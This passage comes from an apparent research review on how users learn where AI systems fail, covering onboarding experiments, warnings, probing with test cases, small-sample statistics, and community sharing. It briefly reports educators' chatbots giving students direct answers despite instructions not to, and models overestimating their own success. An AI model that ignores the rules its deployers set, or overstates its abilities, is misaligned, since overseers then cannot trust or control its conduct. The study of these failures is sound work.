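To examine the second, they treated the subjects and skills with high error ratios as the correct answers and checked how well different methods rediscovered them. Another LLM scored each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect), and its scores agreed closely with a human judge's. IntegrAI's average score was no higher than 3.25 for any model and set of questions. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important and could be misleading. For abstract algebra, for example, IntegrAI produced a vague description about complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning.

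A much simpler method usually did better than IntegrAI. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. Across seven combinations of models and questions, this method scored an average of about 3.6, compared with 2.9 for IntegrAI. For abstract algebra, GPT-4o named field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups. The comparison is a little unfair to IntegrAI because the researchers set it to look only for the model's errors, while its designers built it to find where people should change their behaviour.

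The third possibility was that the measure had missed an improvement. Mozannar and colleagues had used team accuracy, which can stay the same even when people get better at predicting the AI's errors. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, and they could answer yes, no or uncertain. The participants then studied the same automatically generated descriptions as in the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved. The average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (Cohen's d = 0.88), and it was greater for those without graduate training in computer science (20 percentage points) than for the others (11 points).

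If people can improve with IntegrAI's descriptions, poor wording can't be the only reason team accuracy didn't rise. The study also doesn't show directly that the choice of measure was the reason, because the participants didn't answer the questions, so there was no team accuracy to compare.

The study also has several weaknesses as a test of teaching. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers first tried recruiting strangers online, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six people to have understood the task. Participants judged the same questions before and after teaching, and there was no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The lessons were about GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

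The results for individual subjects show that some lessons backfired.

| Subject | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fitted no description | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants improved mainly on subjects that the descriptions mentioned. The subjects where they got worse were easy to mistake for something in the descriptions. For instance, they had correctly learned that the model did well on sociology, but they seem to have extended this to questions about moral scenarios, where the model was weak. Before teaching, they expected the model to fail on 16 of those questions, and afterwards on only three.

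The third row of the table covers the five of the 20 questions that fitted none of the descriptions, for which the right response was "uncertain". Nobody gave that response before teaching, when users had no descriptions to compare the questions with. If the overall score includes these questions, they alone raised it by about 16 percentage points (63% of a quarter of the questions), which would be most of the improvement. They test whether users recognise that a rule doesn't apply, which is a useful skill but different from knowing that the model will fail.

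### Warnings and general training

Many products carry only a generic warning. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes applies to every answer, so its coverage is 1.0, but the error ratio among the answers it covers is the same as the system's overall. The notice may make users more cautious, but it can't help them choose which answers to check. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested such warnings in a randomised trial on clinical decisions and found them ineffective.

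More detailed warnings can change people's attitudes without making them more confident in their decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people learned about the risks of using LLMs to look up health information. Their trust in LLMs fell, especially if the risks concerned health, but they felt no more confident about when to rely on them. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, but they didn't become more confident either. The study measured confidence, so it doesn't show whether people's decisions got better or worse.

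Longer courses do not fully protect people from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. All of them could consult GPT-4o, but the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice that some of them received. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect of the errors.

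Results from schools are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson about AI helped students better manage their use of an LLM in a science task. It also cites a 2025 paper whose title states the opposite result for a short lesson, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. General lessons like these teach people that AI makes mistakes and how to question it, but not necessarily where a particular system fails.

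### Disclosing a specific limitation

Ventura and colleagues tested an approach between a general warning and a failure heuristic. In October 2025, 418 UK adults rated an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with a melanoma risk score, a score for how reliable that prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced it.

Each participant received one of five introductions to the system. One group received only a basic explanation. Three other groups also saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or both. The last group saw both kinds of example and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

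The researchers measured calibration in six ways, each based on the distance between participants' ratings and the AI's performance. Whether people saw good or bad examples made almost no difference. Compared with the basic explanation, disclosing the limitation affected how well people calibrated their trust in individual predictions on three of the six measures, and their estimates of accuracy on four. It had no reliable effect on their answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system.

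The effect may have been modest partly because the information was not actionable by Cabrera's standards. It didn't show which of the 15 predictions were wrong, and participants couldn't take another picture to see whether the result changed.

The set of 15 images that a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, while the introduction explained only about 3% more. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encounter matter more than what they are told beforehand. Some of this difference may come from how calibration was measured. Someone who rated every prediction at 70% would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI was 70% accurate and 20 points off on a set where it was 90% accurate, without noticing any difference between the two. The set of images explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

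The study found no evidence that people became better calibrated as they worked through the images. They never saw which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from, but both of Mozannar's onboarding methods showed the right answer in every lesson.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also suggests that such feedback matters. In its experiments, people adjusted how much they relied on an LLM's advice when they found out whether it had been right. Without that information, they did not significantly calibrate their reliance to the model's abilities. In the final rounds without feedback, the model's advice changed people's minds 89% of the time when they were initially unsure of their answer and 44% of the time when they were confident. Even with feedback, reliance fell to roughly the level of chance only when people were already very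 confident in their own answer and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful.

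## Letting users find a system's limits by testing it

Developers can teach users only about failures that someone has already found. Users can look for others by probing, which means giving a system inputs chosen to show where it succeeds and fails. They can probe with their own kind of work, which a developer's test cases may not resemble. They don't need to know how the system works, but they do need to know the right answers and judge how much they can conclude from a few results.

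### Changing inputs and comparing outputs

The most direct way to probe a system is to change one input and see how the output changes. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a free program from Google for doing this. In the main example, a neural network uses American census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. It gave one person a score of 0.336 for earning that much, so it classed them as earning less than $50,000. When the user raised the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, the score rose to 0.991.

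A user who stopped after that one edit might wrongly conclude that higher capital gains always raise the score. The program can also find the most similar person with the opposite prediction, and that person had no capital gains. A chart of the scores across the whole range of capital gains showed why. The network had learned to associate small gains with low incomes and large gains with high ones, but having no gains, like 90% of the people in the data, did not count against a person.

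A researcher at a large technology company used the tool on a model already in service and found that changing one feature never changed the prediction. This was because a bug had kept that feature from reaching the live model for some time. Wexler and colleagues had hoped that journalists and activists would use the tool too, but it required a trained model and a dataset, so most users were technical. The evidence for the tool consists of case studies and workshops, which don't show whether it helps people decide when to trust a model.

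People can also test a system by comparing outputs. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows developers two models' answers to the same prompts side by side and helps them see when and why one does better. *RELIC* (2023) describes a tool for people who use LLMs to write. It draws several answers from one model and shows where they differ on the facts. Its users found it helpful.

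### Predicting success before seeing the answer

After seeing a chatbot fail, people can easily believe they would have expected it. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a quiz that prevents this by having players read a question and enter the probability that GPT-4 will answer it correctly before they find out whether it did.

The quiz scores players by log-loss, and lower scores are better. If a player enters probability p that GPT-4 will succeed, the loss is −ln p when it succeeds and −ln(1 − p) when it fails. An answer of 90% therefore gives a loss of 0.11 if GPT-4 succeeds and 2.30 if it fails, while an answer of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 either way.

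A results page from Carlini lists other players' average loss on each of 28 questions. Entering 50% on every question would give a loss of 0.69. The players did better than that on only two questions, the capital of France (0.12) and a calculus problem (0.56). Their average loss was 2.22 on choosing the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe, and 1.40 over all 28 questions, about twice the loss from entering 50%.

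Most players may still have guessed right. A player who enters 99.9% and is wrong loses 6.9, so one such player in five would bring the average to about 1.4 even if everyone else predicted almost perfectly. The scores show that players were often far too confident. The questions may also be unusually hard to predict, since Carlini asks readers to suggest ones that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses.

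Teachers can use the quiz in class. A lab exercise on the website of SIUE, a university in Illinois, had students play it and then describe their strategy. One student wrote that they started with assumptions about GPT-4's strengths, adjusted them as the results came in, and decided that it was good at recalling facts but struggled with complex logic. Nobody checked whether this rule helped the student predict new answers. Carlini warns that the quiz covers GPT-4 as it was at launch, and that newer models probably behave very differently.

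### Classroom games

Some classroom games let students see that an LLM can answer the same question in different ways. In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) adapted Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. An LLM plays the player who thinks of the object, but its instructions don't specify one. After the game, students can return to an earlier question and ask it again with the same preceding conversation. In one session, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Is it relatively small?" with yes 14 times and no twice. The object at the end of the game was a lamp after a yes and a car after a no.

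Neither answer was right or wrong, because there was no object to compare it with. Tufino explains that answers to ordinary physics problems vary much less because those problems allow few answers. Repeating a question therefore shows how stable an answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

Other games teach how LLMs produce text. *LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) describes workshops where people count by hand which words follow which in a children's book, then roll dice to write new sentences from the counts. About 400 people have taken part, many of them senior Australian public servants. They enjoyed it, and the most common lesson they reported was that LLMs do probability on a large scale and don't reason. They can't use that belief to predict which tasks an LLM will get wrong.

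In *Using Games to Learn How Large Language Models Work*, Chen and Pu (2026) propose two more games. In one, players try to guess which sequences of coloured shapes belong to a hidden set, much as an LLM learns which words tend to follow others. In the other, a player and a computer build an answer together, one word at a time. Both are early designs with no results yet.

One further design asks users to correct the reasons a system gives for its answers. The evidence for these designs is uneven.

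| Design | Evidence about its effect on users |
|---|---|
| Changing inputs | A controlled experiment found better understanding and no change in trust |
| Comparing outputs | A controlled experiment found that users spotted more errors and rated the descriptions as less reliable |
| Predicting success | Players' scores, but no test of whether they improve |
| Correcting reasons | A controlled experiment found no improvement in reliance |
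| Classroom games | Favourable reports from teachers and participants |

### A probe worked through

A test starts with a suspicion about where the system fails, and errors that people have already noticed are a good source of suspicions. In *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), a blind user describes a reading app that read the date 10/01 on a work document as 1 October, when the correct date was 10 January. Another user might suspect that a chatbot makes the same mistake with letters from Britain, where the day comes before the month.

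She writes ten short letters, each with a British address and a different deadline. She saves two versions of each letter, identical except that one gives the date in numbers (10/01) and the other spells out the month (10 January). Because she wrote the letters, she knows every right answer. She then asks the chatbot for the deadline five times per version, for a total of 100 trials, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.

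Suppose the chatbot gets 21 of the 50 trials with numbers wrong, and one of the 50 with the month spelled out. Each letter was used in five trials per format, so she compares the results by letter rather than treating the 50 trials as separate pieces of evidence. The version with numbers does worse for seven letters, and the two versions do equally well for the other three. If the format made no difference, the chance that the same version would do worse for all seven is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%.

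Her suspicion now looks right, but the rule may be too broad. She writes ten more letters with dates such as 25/01, which can't be read with the month first, and the chatbot gets one of 50 trials wrong. Her failure heuristic becomes "check numeric dates when the day is 12 or lower". On the letters that fit it, the error ratio was 21/29, or about 0.7. Without this step, she would have wasted time checking many dates that the chatbot reads reliably.

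A user who investigates many suspicions will sometimes find a pattern by luck. If 20 suspicions were all groundless, the chance of at least one result as striking as seven letters out of seven would be about 27%. Repeating the probe with new letters is an easy way to guard against this.

### What ten successes prove

Most people test far less than this. If a chatbot fails 10% of the time, the probability that it passes all of ten independent trials is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. More than a third of people who tried it on ten tasks would therefore see no failures, and they may well feel that they know the system.

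The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n successes and no failures. The 95% bound is the failure rate f at which a run of n successes would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Successes in a row | Chance of this if the system fails 10% of the time | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% bound) |
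|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 3% |

A system that fails on a quarter of all cases can still succeed ten times in a row. In the assembly-line game by Bansal and colleagues, accepting Marvin's label was worthwhile only if the label was more than 80% likely to be right. A player who wanted to be 95% confident of that for one kind of object would need to see 14 correct labels in a row.

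A single failure is also weak evidence of how often a system fails. One failure in ten trials is compatible with a failure rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%, so a user who gives up on a tool after one mistake in ten tries may be abandoning a very reliable one.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the user will meet later. Ten answers to one prompt are evidence mainly about that prompt, and ten successes on short letters are weak evidence of how the system handles long contracts. If a user deliberately picks hard cases, the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in everyday use.

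Few users have time for 100 trials of every kind of task. They need far fewer trials to detect a large difference between two kinds of case than to show that failures are rare. In the example, ten pairs of letters were enough to reveal the problem with dates, but the 50 trials with spelled-out months were not enough to show that the chatbot almost never gets those wrong.

### The admissions experiment

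Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested whether people understand an algorithm better when they can change its inputs. In August 2018, they recruited 199 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. The participants tried to understand an algorithm that sorted applicants for a master's degree into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept.

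Some participants could change an applicant's grades, test scores and other details and see the new decision. Others could only browse a fixed set of applicants and decisions. Half of each group also saw a chart of how the algorithm added up the details, which made four groups in all. A fifth group saw only a list of the details that the algorithm considered.

All participants took a 12-question quiz about what the algorithm would do. Some questions hid the name of a detail and asked how raising it would affect the decision, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already believed about admissions. The figures below come from the paper's statistical model.

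| What participants had | Quiz score (out of 12) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| List of details only | 4.6 | 4.8 minutes |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 minutes |
| Fixed applicants and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 minutes |
| Changeable applicants | 6.9 | 10.0 minutes |
| Changeable applicants and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 minutes |

People who could change the inputs got about two more answers right and took 4.75 minutes longer. They also felt that they understood the algorithm better. The chart raised scores by about one right answer but didn't make people feel that they understood more. Participants with a bachelor's degree scored higher, but there was no sign that having a degree affected how much the interactive version helped.

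Some of the gain may have come from people spending more time on the task, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the interface itself. In practice, though, an interface may be useful because people explore it for longer.

Trust in the algorithm was about the same in all five groups. Some participants said they disliked the idea of a machine making such decisions, or wanted to argue their case to a person. Learning how the algorithm weighs test scores doesn't remove either objection.

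The experiment didn't measure calibration, so unchanged trust doesn't show that calibration failed. In the quiz, participants predicted what the algorithm would decide but didn't judge whether the decision would be right, and admissions decisions seldom have a single right answer. In Bansal and colleagues' terms, participants learned about the algorithm's decision boundary, not its error boundary. To learn about errors by changing inputs, users also need to know what the output should have been.

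### The debugging experiment

*To Err Is AI!* (He et al.) gave users the right answers during a practice exercise. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they answered alone, then saw an AI's advice with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted, and gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after, and the AI was right on eight in each set. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

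In the exercise, which the researchers called debugging, participants worked through eight more reviews. For each one, they saw the AI's verdict and highlights whose colours showed how strongly each word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". They could correct the highlights and had to say whether the verdict was right. After each review, they learned whether it was and which highlights they should have changed. For instance, the AI had counted "hotel" as a sign of deception when the word was neutral.

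The researchers chose the eight reviews to show two things: that the AI can be wrong, and that its highlights aren't always helpful. It was wrong on half of them. Three groups of about 60 people saw the reviews in different orders:

- in random order;
- from good to bad, starting with right advice and helpful highlights and ending with wrong advice and unhelpful ones;
- from bad to good, the reverse.

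A control group of 57 people judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without any feedback.

He and colleagues expected participants to become better at estimating the AI's performance and at choosing when to follow it, but neither happened. The table combines the three groups that did the exercise.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
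| Right advice followed (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Wrong advice followed (1 − RSR) | 36% | 39% |

Participants followed the AI less when it was right and no less when it was wrong. Of these changes, only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant. The last row is particularly uncertain because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice per set. Before the exercise, participants estimated that the AI was right on about six of ten reviews. They gave almost the same estimate afterwards, although the true figure was eight. Their answers to a trust questionnaire didn't change significantly either.

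The group that went from bad to good had the largest drop, from following 43% of the AI's correct advice before the exercise to 29% after it. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses first left a bad impression that its later successes didn't repair. In the group that went from good to bad, 14 of 60 people finished with scores that matched or beat the AI's, compared with nine in each of the other two exercise groups. In the control group, which did no exercise, 11 of 57 people also matched or beat the AI. The differences between the orders were not statistically significant, so the order may matter, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

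The high share of failures in the exercise may also explain why participants relied on the AI less. A participant who took the eight reviews as typical would have concluded that the AI was wrong half the time, when it was wrong on only one in five of the other reviews, and could sensibly have relied on it less as a result. However, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy barely changed, so this can't be the whole explanation. An exercise with a realistic share of failures would be the obvious test, but He and colleagues did not try one.

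A simpler explanation is that participants could learn little from the exercise about when the AI fails. The researchers chose reviews based on their highlights and left the correctness of the advice to chance, so nothing in the design gave the AI's mistakes a common pattern. Participants practised correcting individual words. They could learn that the AI makes mistakes, but they were given no rule for when to expect them, such as the one about short reviews that Cabrera and colleagues displayed in their experiment.

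The exercise may not have caused the decline. He and colleagues found no significant difference in how much each group, including the control group, changed between the two sets of reviews. Participants spent 51 minutes on a study that should have taken 30, so tiredness could have lowered everyone's scores.

Free exploration would avoid one of these problems, because users could follow up a failure with similar cases until they found a pattern. In the debugging exercise, they had to move on to the next review. But it could make the other problem worse. People who look for failures will find more of them than they would in everyday use, and they may come away with the same bad impression. Exploration would also help only if users could recognise a failure, which most people can't do with fake reviews unless someone tells them the answer.

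### How blind people test image descriptions

Blind people who use apps to describe their surroundings face this difficulty every day, because they can't compare a description with the picture. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 of them in September and October 2023. All used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that reads text and describes scenes, and seven also used Be My AI, which was based on GPT-4.

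Many users tested the apps where they already knew the answer and a mistake would do no harm. One person tried Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands of drink that the bar didn't sell. They suspected that it had recognised a bottle of tequila, assumed that the next one was tequila too, and made up a brand. Others checked the apps' answers by touch and hearing. When an app said a packet might be an ice pop or ice cream bar, the user could feel that it was corn on the cob.

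Some participants tested the apps with help from sighted people. One compared results with a sighted partner and worked out that text recognition works poorly on colourful packaging. Checking could also show that an app was right. A teacher doubted a description that put a vending machine in the staff room because they had never come across one in a staff room, but a colleague confirmed it was there.

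Participants also compared apps with each other, but this didn't always resolve their uncertainty. One app described an object as a clock and another described it as a hat, leaving the user unsure whether it was either. The interviews show how people test apps, but not how many errors the tests catch. Testing in familiar places is also limited because people need descriptions most in unfamiliar ones.

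Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, studied this habit of comparing apps in a controlled experiment. Fifteen blind and low-vision people looked for unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. For three images, they had one description per image. For another three, they had a list of nine descriptions per image, three each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the remaining three, software had merged the nine descriptions of each image into one text that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed.

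| | One description | List of nine | Merged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or unverifiable claims found | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

People found many more unreliable claims when they could compare descriptions, and false alarms didn't become a larger share of what they reported. That share was about one in eight with the merged text and about one in five with a single description. This is better evidence that people can tell unreliable claims from reliable ones than anything in the debugging experiment.

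The improvement is smaller than it looks, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims to find than one does. The researchers counted how many wrong claims people found, but not what share of all the errors they found. They had also chosen difficult images, so lower ratings were probably justified. The experiment doesn't show whether people would still rate accurate descriptions highly.

When participants had several descriptions, the descriptions disagreed on at least 94% of the claims that participants reported. Comparing descriptions doesn't reveal errors that the models share, so if all three misread a label in the same way, their agreement would be falsely reassuring. People also notice contradictions within a single answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large experiment in which inconsistencies in an LLM's explanations affected how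 much people relied on it.

### Teachers who tested their own chatbots

Users who test a system on their own initiative may try only what they would do themselves. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, were able to compare people's tests of chatbots with how others later used them. They studied 87 university educators who had taken an online AI course that included instruction on evaluating AI answers. The educators wrote instructions for 214 chatbots, which had tasks such as tutoring students or answering questions about a course. The platform recorded every conversation, including both the educators' tests and later use by others.

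The typical educator held three test conversations. If a chatbot had a fault that appeared in one conversation in ten, three tests would miss it 73% of the time. Of the chatbots that had any tests, 61% had all of them on a single day. Builders repeatedly tested and refined only 14% of the chatbots.

Students and staff later held 902 conversations with 36 of the chatbots. The builders' tests had covered 91% of the ordinary ways people used each chatbot, but only six of the 23 ways people tried to misuse one, such as getting it to write their assignment or just give them the answer.

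Giving away answers accounted for 38% of the chatbots' failures in real use but only 4% of those in the builders' tests. In 92% of these cases, the builder had told the chatbot not to give direct answers but had not checked whether it would follow the rule. Xiao and colleagues suggest that teachers naturally act like cooperative students when they test, and propose teaching them to try the kinds of misuse that earlier students attempted.

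Chatbots that had more test conversations did not fail less often in use. But the study covered only 36 chatbots, so this is weak evidence that testing doesn't help. The platform also kept no history of changes to the instructions, so the researchers couldn't tell how often a test led to a fix. Builders may have tested more when they expected trouble. The study had no comparison group, but it shows that a user's own tests can be a poor sample of what other people will do.

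### Asking the model where it will fail

Asking a model how likely it is to succeed takes less effort than testing it, but the answer may be too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that every model they tested was overconfident.

In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and then attempted the tasks separately. All of them predicted more successes than they achieved, but most gave higher estimates, on average, to the tasks they went on to solve than to those they failed. A user could therefore learn something by comparing a model's estimates for two tasks, even though both are probably too high. Larger and newer models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail,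 although overconfidence declined from weaker to stronger Claude models.

The second experiment tested whether feedback helps. A model received nine offers of work, one after another, and could accept or decline each. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation.

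Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to decline more offers and earned much more as a result. GPT-4.1 barely changed and still earned about nothing. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, and only slightly by getting better at telling which tasks they could solve. After eight offers, every model still predicted success more than half the time.

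These experiments tested models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have since released stronger ones. Barkan and colleagues also didn't study whether people make better decisions when they see a model's estimates. A user can partly correct for overconfidence by recording a model's estimates and results. If a model estimated a 90% chance of success on each of 30 similar tasks and solved 18, 60% is a better guess for the next one.

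A model's estimate of whether it will succeed at a task doesn't reliably improve once it has started work. In the third experiment, models worked through longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after each step. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

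## How online communities share what works and what fails

Even a careful user can test only a small part of what an AI system does. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that spoils one task in 200. Someone who gives it 30 tasks has a 14% chance of seeing the fault, and almost no chance of seeing it often enough to work out when it happens. If 1,000 such users compare notes on a forum, they will have seen the fault about 150 times between them, and one of them may notice what those cases have in common.

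Users who can't judge an AI's answer may also find someone on a forum who knows the right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a model that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time if they never learned the right answers.

Some forum members also run tests that few people would run for themselves. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on Reddit threads, including one about 52 controlled benchmarks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

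### What programmers learn from each other

In *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account of how such exchanges affect trust. In July and August 2022 they interviewed 17 programmers about tools that suggest code as a person types, such as GitHub Copilot, which had become generally available that June. All 17 had read or posted about these tools online, so the interviews show how people who already use online communities think they benefit, but can't show whether they are right.

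Cheng and colleagues found two kinds of help. The first is other people's experiences with a tool, which shaped what the programmers expected. One had read that a tool called Tabnine wrote 20–30% of the code in a file, found that it mostly just completed lines, and stopped using it. Another, who had watched a video of a similar tool, Kite, succeeding and failing, never expected it to write whole files and so wasn't disappointed.

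The experiences people share can also help others learn when a tool is likely to fail. One programmer wanted good suggestions from Kite in a project with several programming languages. After learning from other users that Kite did badly in some of them, the programmer decided to stick to one language. In other threads, people posted bizarre suggestions and tried to work out which words in the prompt had caused them. Some programmers learned about risks they had never considered, such as disputes over the licensing of generated code, or suggestions that contained other people's private keys.

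The second kind of help is a signal about the quality of a particular piece of code. A programmer who doubts a suggestion from Copilot can look for a similar solution on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. There they can see how many people voted for it, whether the person who asked the question accepted it, what objections others raised and how experienced its author is. One participant got a working but inefficient function from Copilot and thought people on Stack Overflow would have pointed out the inefficiency and suggested something better.

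Looking for such signals takes time, which the tools are supposed to save. One participant liked Copilot because it saved them from opening 50 browser tabs. The signals are also indirect, because people voted for a solution that resembles the AI's suggestion but may differ from it in an important line.

### What makes a failure report usable

The programmers wanted four things from a post about an AI tool. The table illustrates each one with the earlier example of a user who found that a chatbot misread numeric dates in British letters.

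| What readers want | What the post about dates would include |
|---|---|
| A vivid description, with an explanation | The prompt, one of the letters, the wrong answer, and the suspicion that the chatbot reads the month first |
| A realistic task | Letters like those the user handles at work |
| A range of uses | The dates it reads reliably, such as 10 January and 25/01 |
| Details of the setup | The model and version, its settings and the date of the test |

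A post that said only "this chatbot can't read dates" would be much less useful, because readers couldn't repeat the test or tell which dates to check.

One programmer suggested testing Copilot on realistic tasks by leaving it running during ordinary work and noting whether its suggestions helped. This gives better evidence than a demonstration because the person doesn't choose tasks for their results. It would also record routine successes that people don't think to post.

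The range of uses matters because people can learn little from one example about where a tool stops working. A participant who introduced friends to Copilot always showed them several languages. Copilot could write a complex function in OCaml, a language relatively few people use, but got stuck on basic tags in HTML, the language of web pages. Someone who saw only one of these examples would misjudge Copilot.

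Setup details let readers try a task themselves, which many wanted to do before deciding how much to trust a tool. One participant who read about a failure tried to reproduce it before giving up on Copilot.

Cheng and colleagues also identified three obstacles to sharing. People had no dedicated place to share, and on Twitter and Reddit, specific experiences were hard to find among arguments about whether AI would take people's jobs. Sharing also took effort, since a written post couldn't easily show which code came from the programmer and which from Copilot. One participant stayed up until about 7 a.m. preparing a video. People also took more care over public posts than over messages to friends because they worried about what others would think of them.

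The third obstacle was missing detail. People seldom shared their editor settings, for example, so others couldn't reproduce what they had seen. Some participants dismissed claims they couldn't verify as "misinformation", although a different setup might have explained the different results. The second and third obstacles are connected because the details that make a report useful also take time to write, so a forum is likely to contain many more quick complaints than careful reports.

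### Proposals for putting the community inside the tool

In August 2022 the researchers showed mock-ups of possible features to another 11 programmers, all of whom had used Copilot.

| Proposal | What participants liked | What they objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Figures for how many users accepted, edited or rejected a suggestion | Evidence based on many people | Code that others accept may still fail in one's own project |
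| A breakdown of those users by job title | Beginners could see what senior programmers did | A title doesn't show experience with the task, and contributors want control over their data |
| Short recordings of other users, shown beside the code | Help with surprising suggestions | Too many clicks, with no way to tell which recordings are worth watching |
| A separate website with short recordings and projects to copy | A good place to learn general strategies | Recordings should be longer and explain more, they might reveal secrets, and copying a whole project is too much work for trying one prompt |

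Participants disagreed most about the figures for accepted suggestions. Some thought a high acceptance rate would make a suggestion safe to use, while others would pay attention only to an extreme figure, such as 90% rejected. One said that if the code had a bug in their own case, "it's like 100 percent fail for me". Another often rejected suggestions just because they were experimenting, so a rejection didn't mean the code was bad. Participants wanted to know why people had accepted or rejected a suggestion and how similar those people's problems were to their own.

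Many also worried about interruptions. They preferred a small sign they could take in at a glance, with details for anyone who wanted them. The mock-ups were PowerPoint slides, so the sessions produced opinions about the features but no evidence of how the features would affect people's decisions.

### The MATCH model and its extension

To explain how communities affect trust, Cheng and colleagues built on MATCH, the model in which Liao and Sundar set out their account of trust cues and heuristics. It has three parts:

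- **The AI model's attributes**, which determine how much trust it deserves. These are its ability, the good intentions behind its design, and the soundness of the process by which it reaches its results.
- **The system's affordances**, which are the places where users can find cues to those attributes. They include the AI's output, information about how it works or performs, and the ways in which people interact with it.
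- **The user's judgement.** Users may examine the cues carefully or apply a mental shortcut, and are more likely to use a shortcut if they lack the knowledge or motivation for a careful examination.

In this model, a cue is "warranted" if the system's makers use it truthfully, it reflects at least one of the attributes, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated judgements. Other users' reviews can qualify even though they come from outside the AI model. Liao and Sundar imagine an app that suggests diagnoses to patients and shows them doctors' ratings of its suggestions. Patients who trust the highly rated suggestions are using a good shortcut, because doctors can judge a diagnosis.

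Ratings from other patients would be weaker evidence, since few patients can tell whether a diagnosis is right. The ratings could still trigger the bandwagon heuristic, the tendency to follow the opinion of many others.

MATCH mainly describes one person using one system. Cheng and colleagues added two ways a community can affect that person's judgment. In collective sensemaking, people learn from others' experiences what the system can do and where it fails. With community heuristics, they use votes, comments and the standing of contributors as shortcuts for judging a particular output.

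Through collective sensemaking, users can learn a rule about when an AI system fails and apply it to cases nobody has discussed. For example, a programmer who learns that a tool does badly in one language can use that knowledge on new code. Community heuristics, such as votes, help users decide whether to trust only those outputs that others have already seen, so a high vote for one function doesn't help a programmer judge a new one.

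The extension is a theory based on what people said in interviews. Cheng and colleagues describe the resulting trust as appropriate, but they did not compare anyone's trust with how well a tool performed.

### Capabilities and limits in 122,506 Reddit conversations

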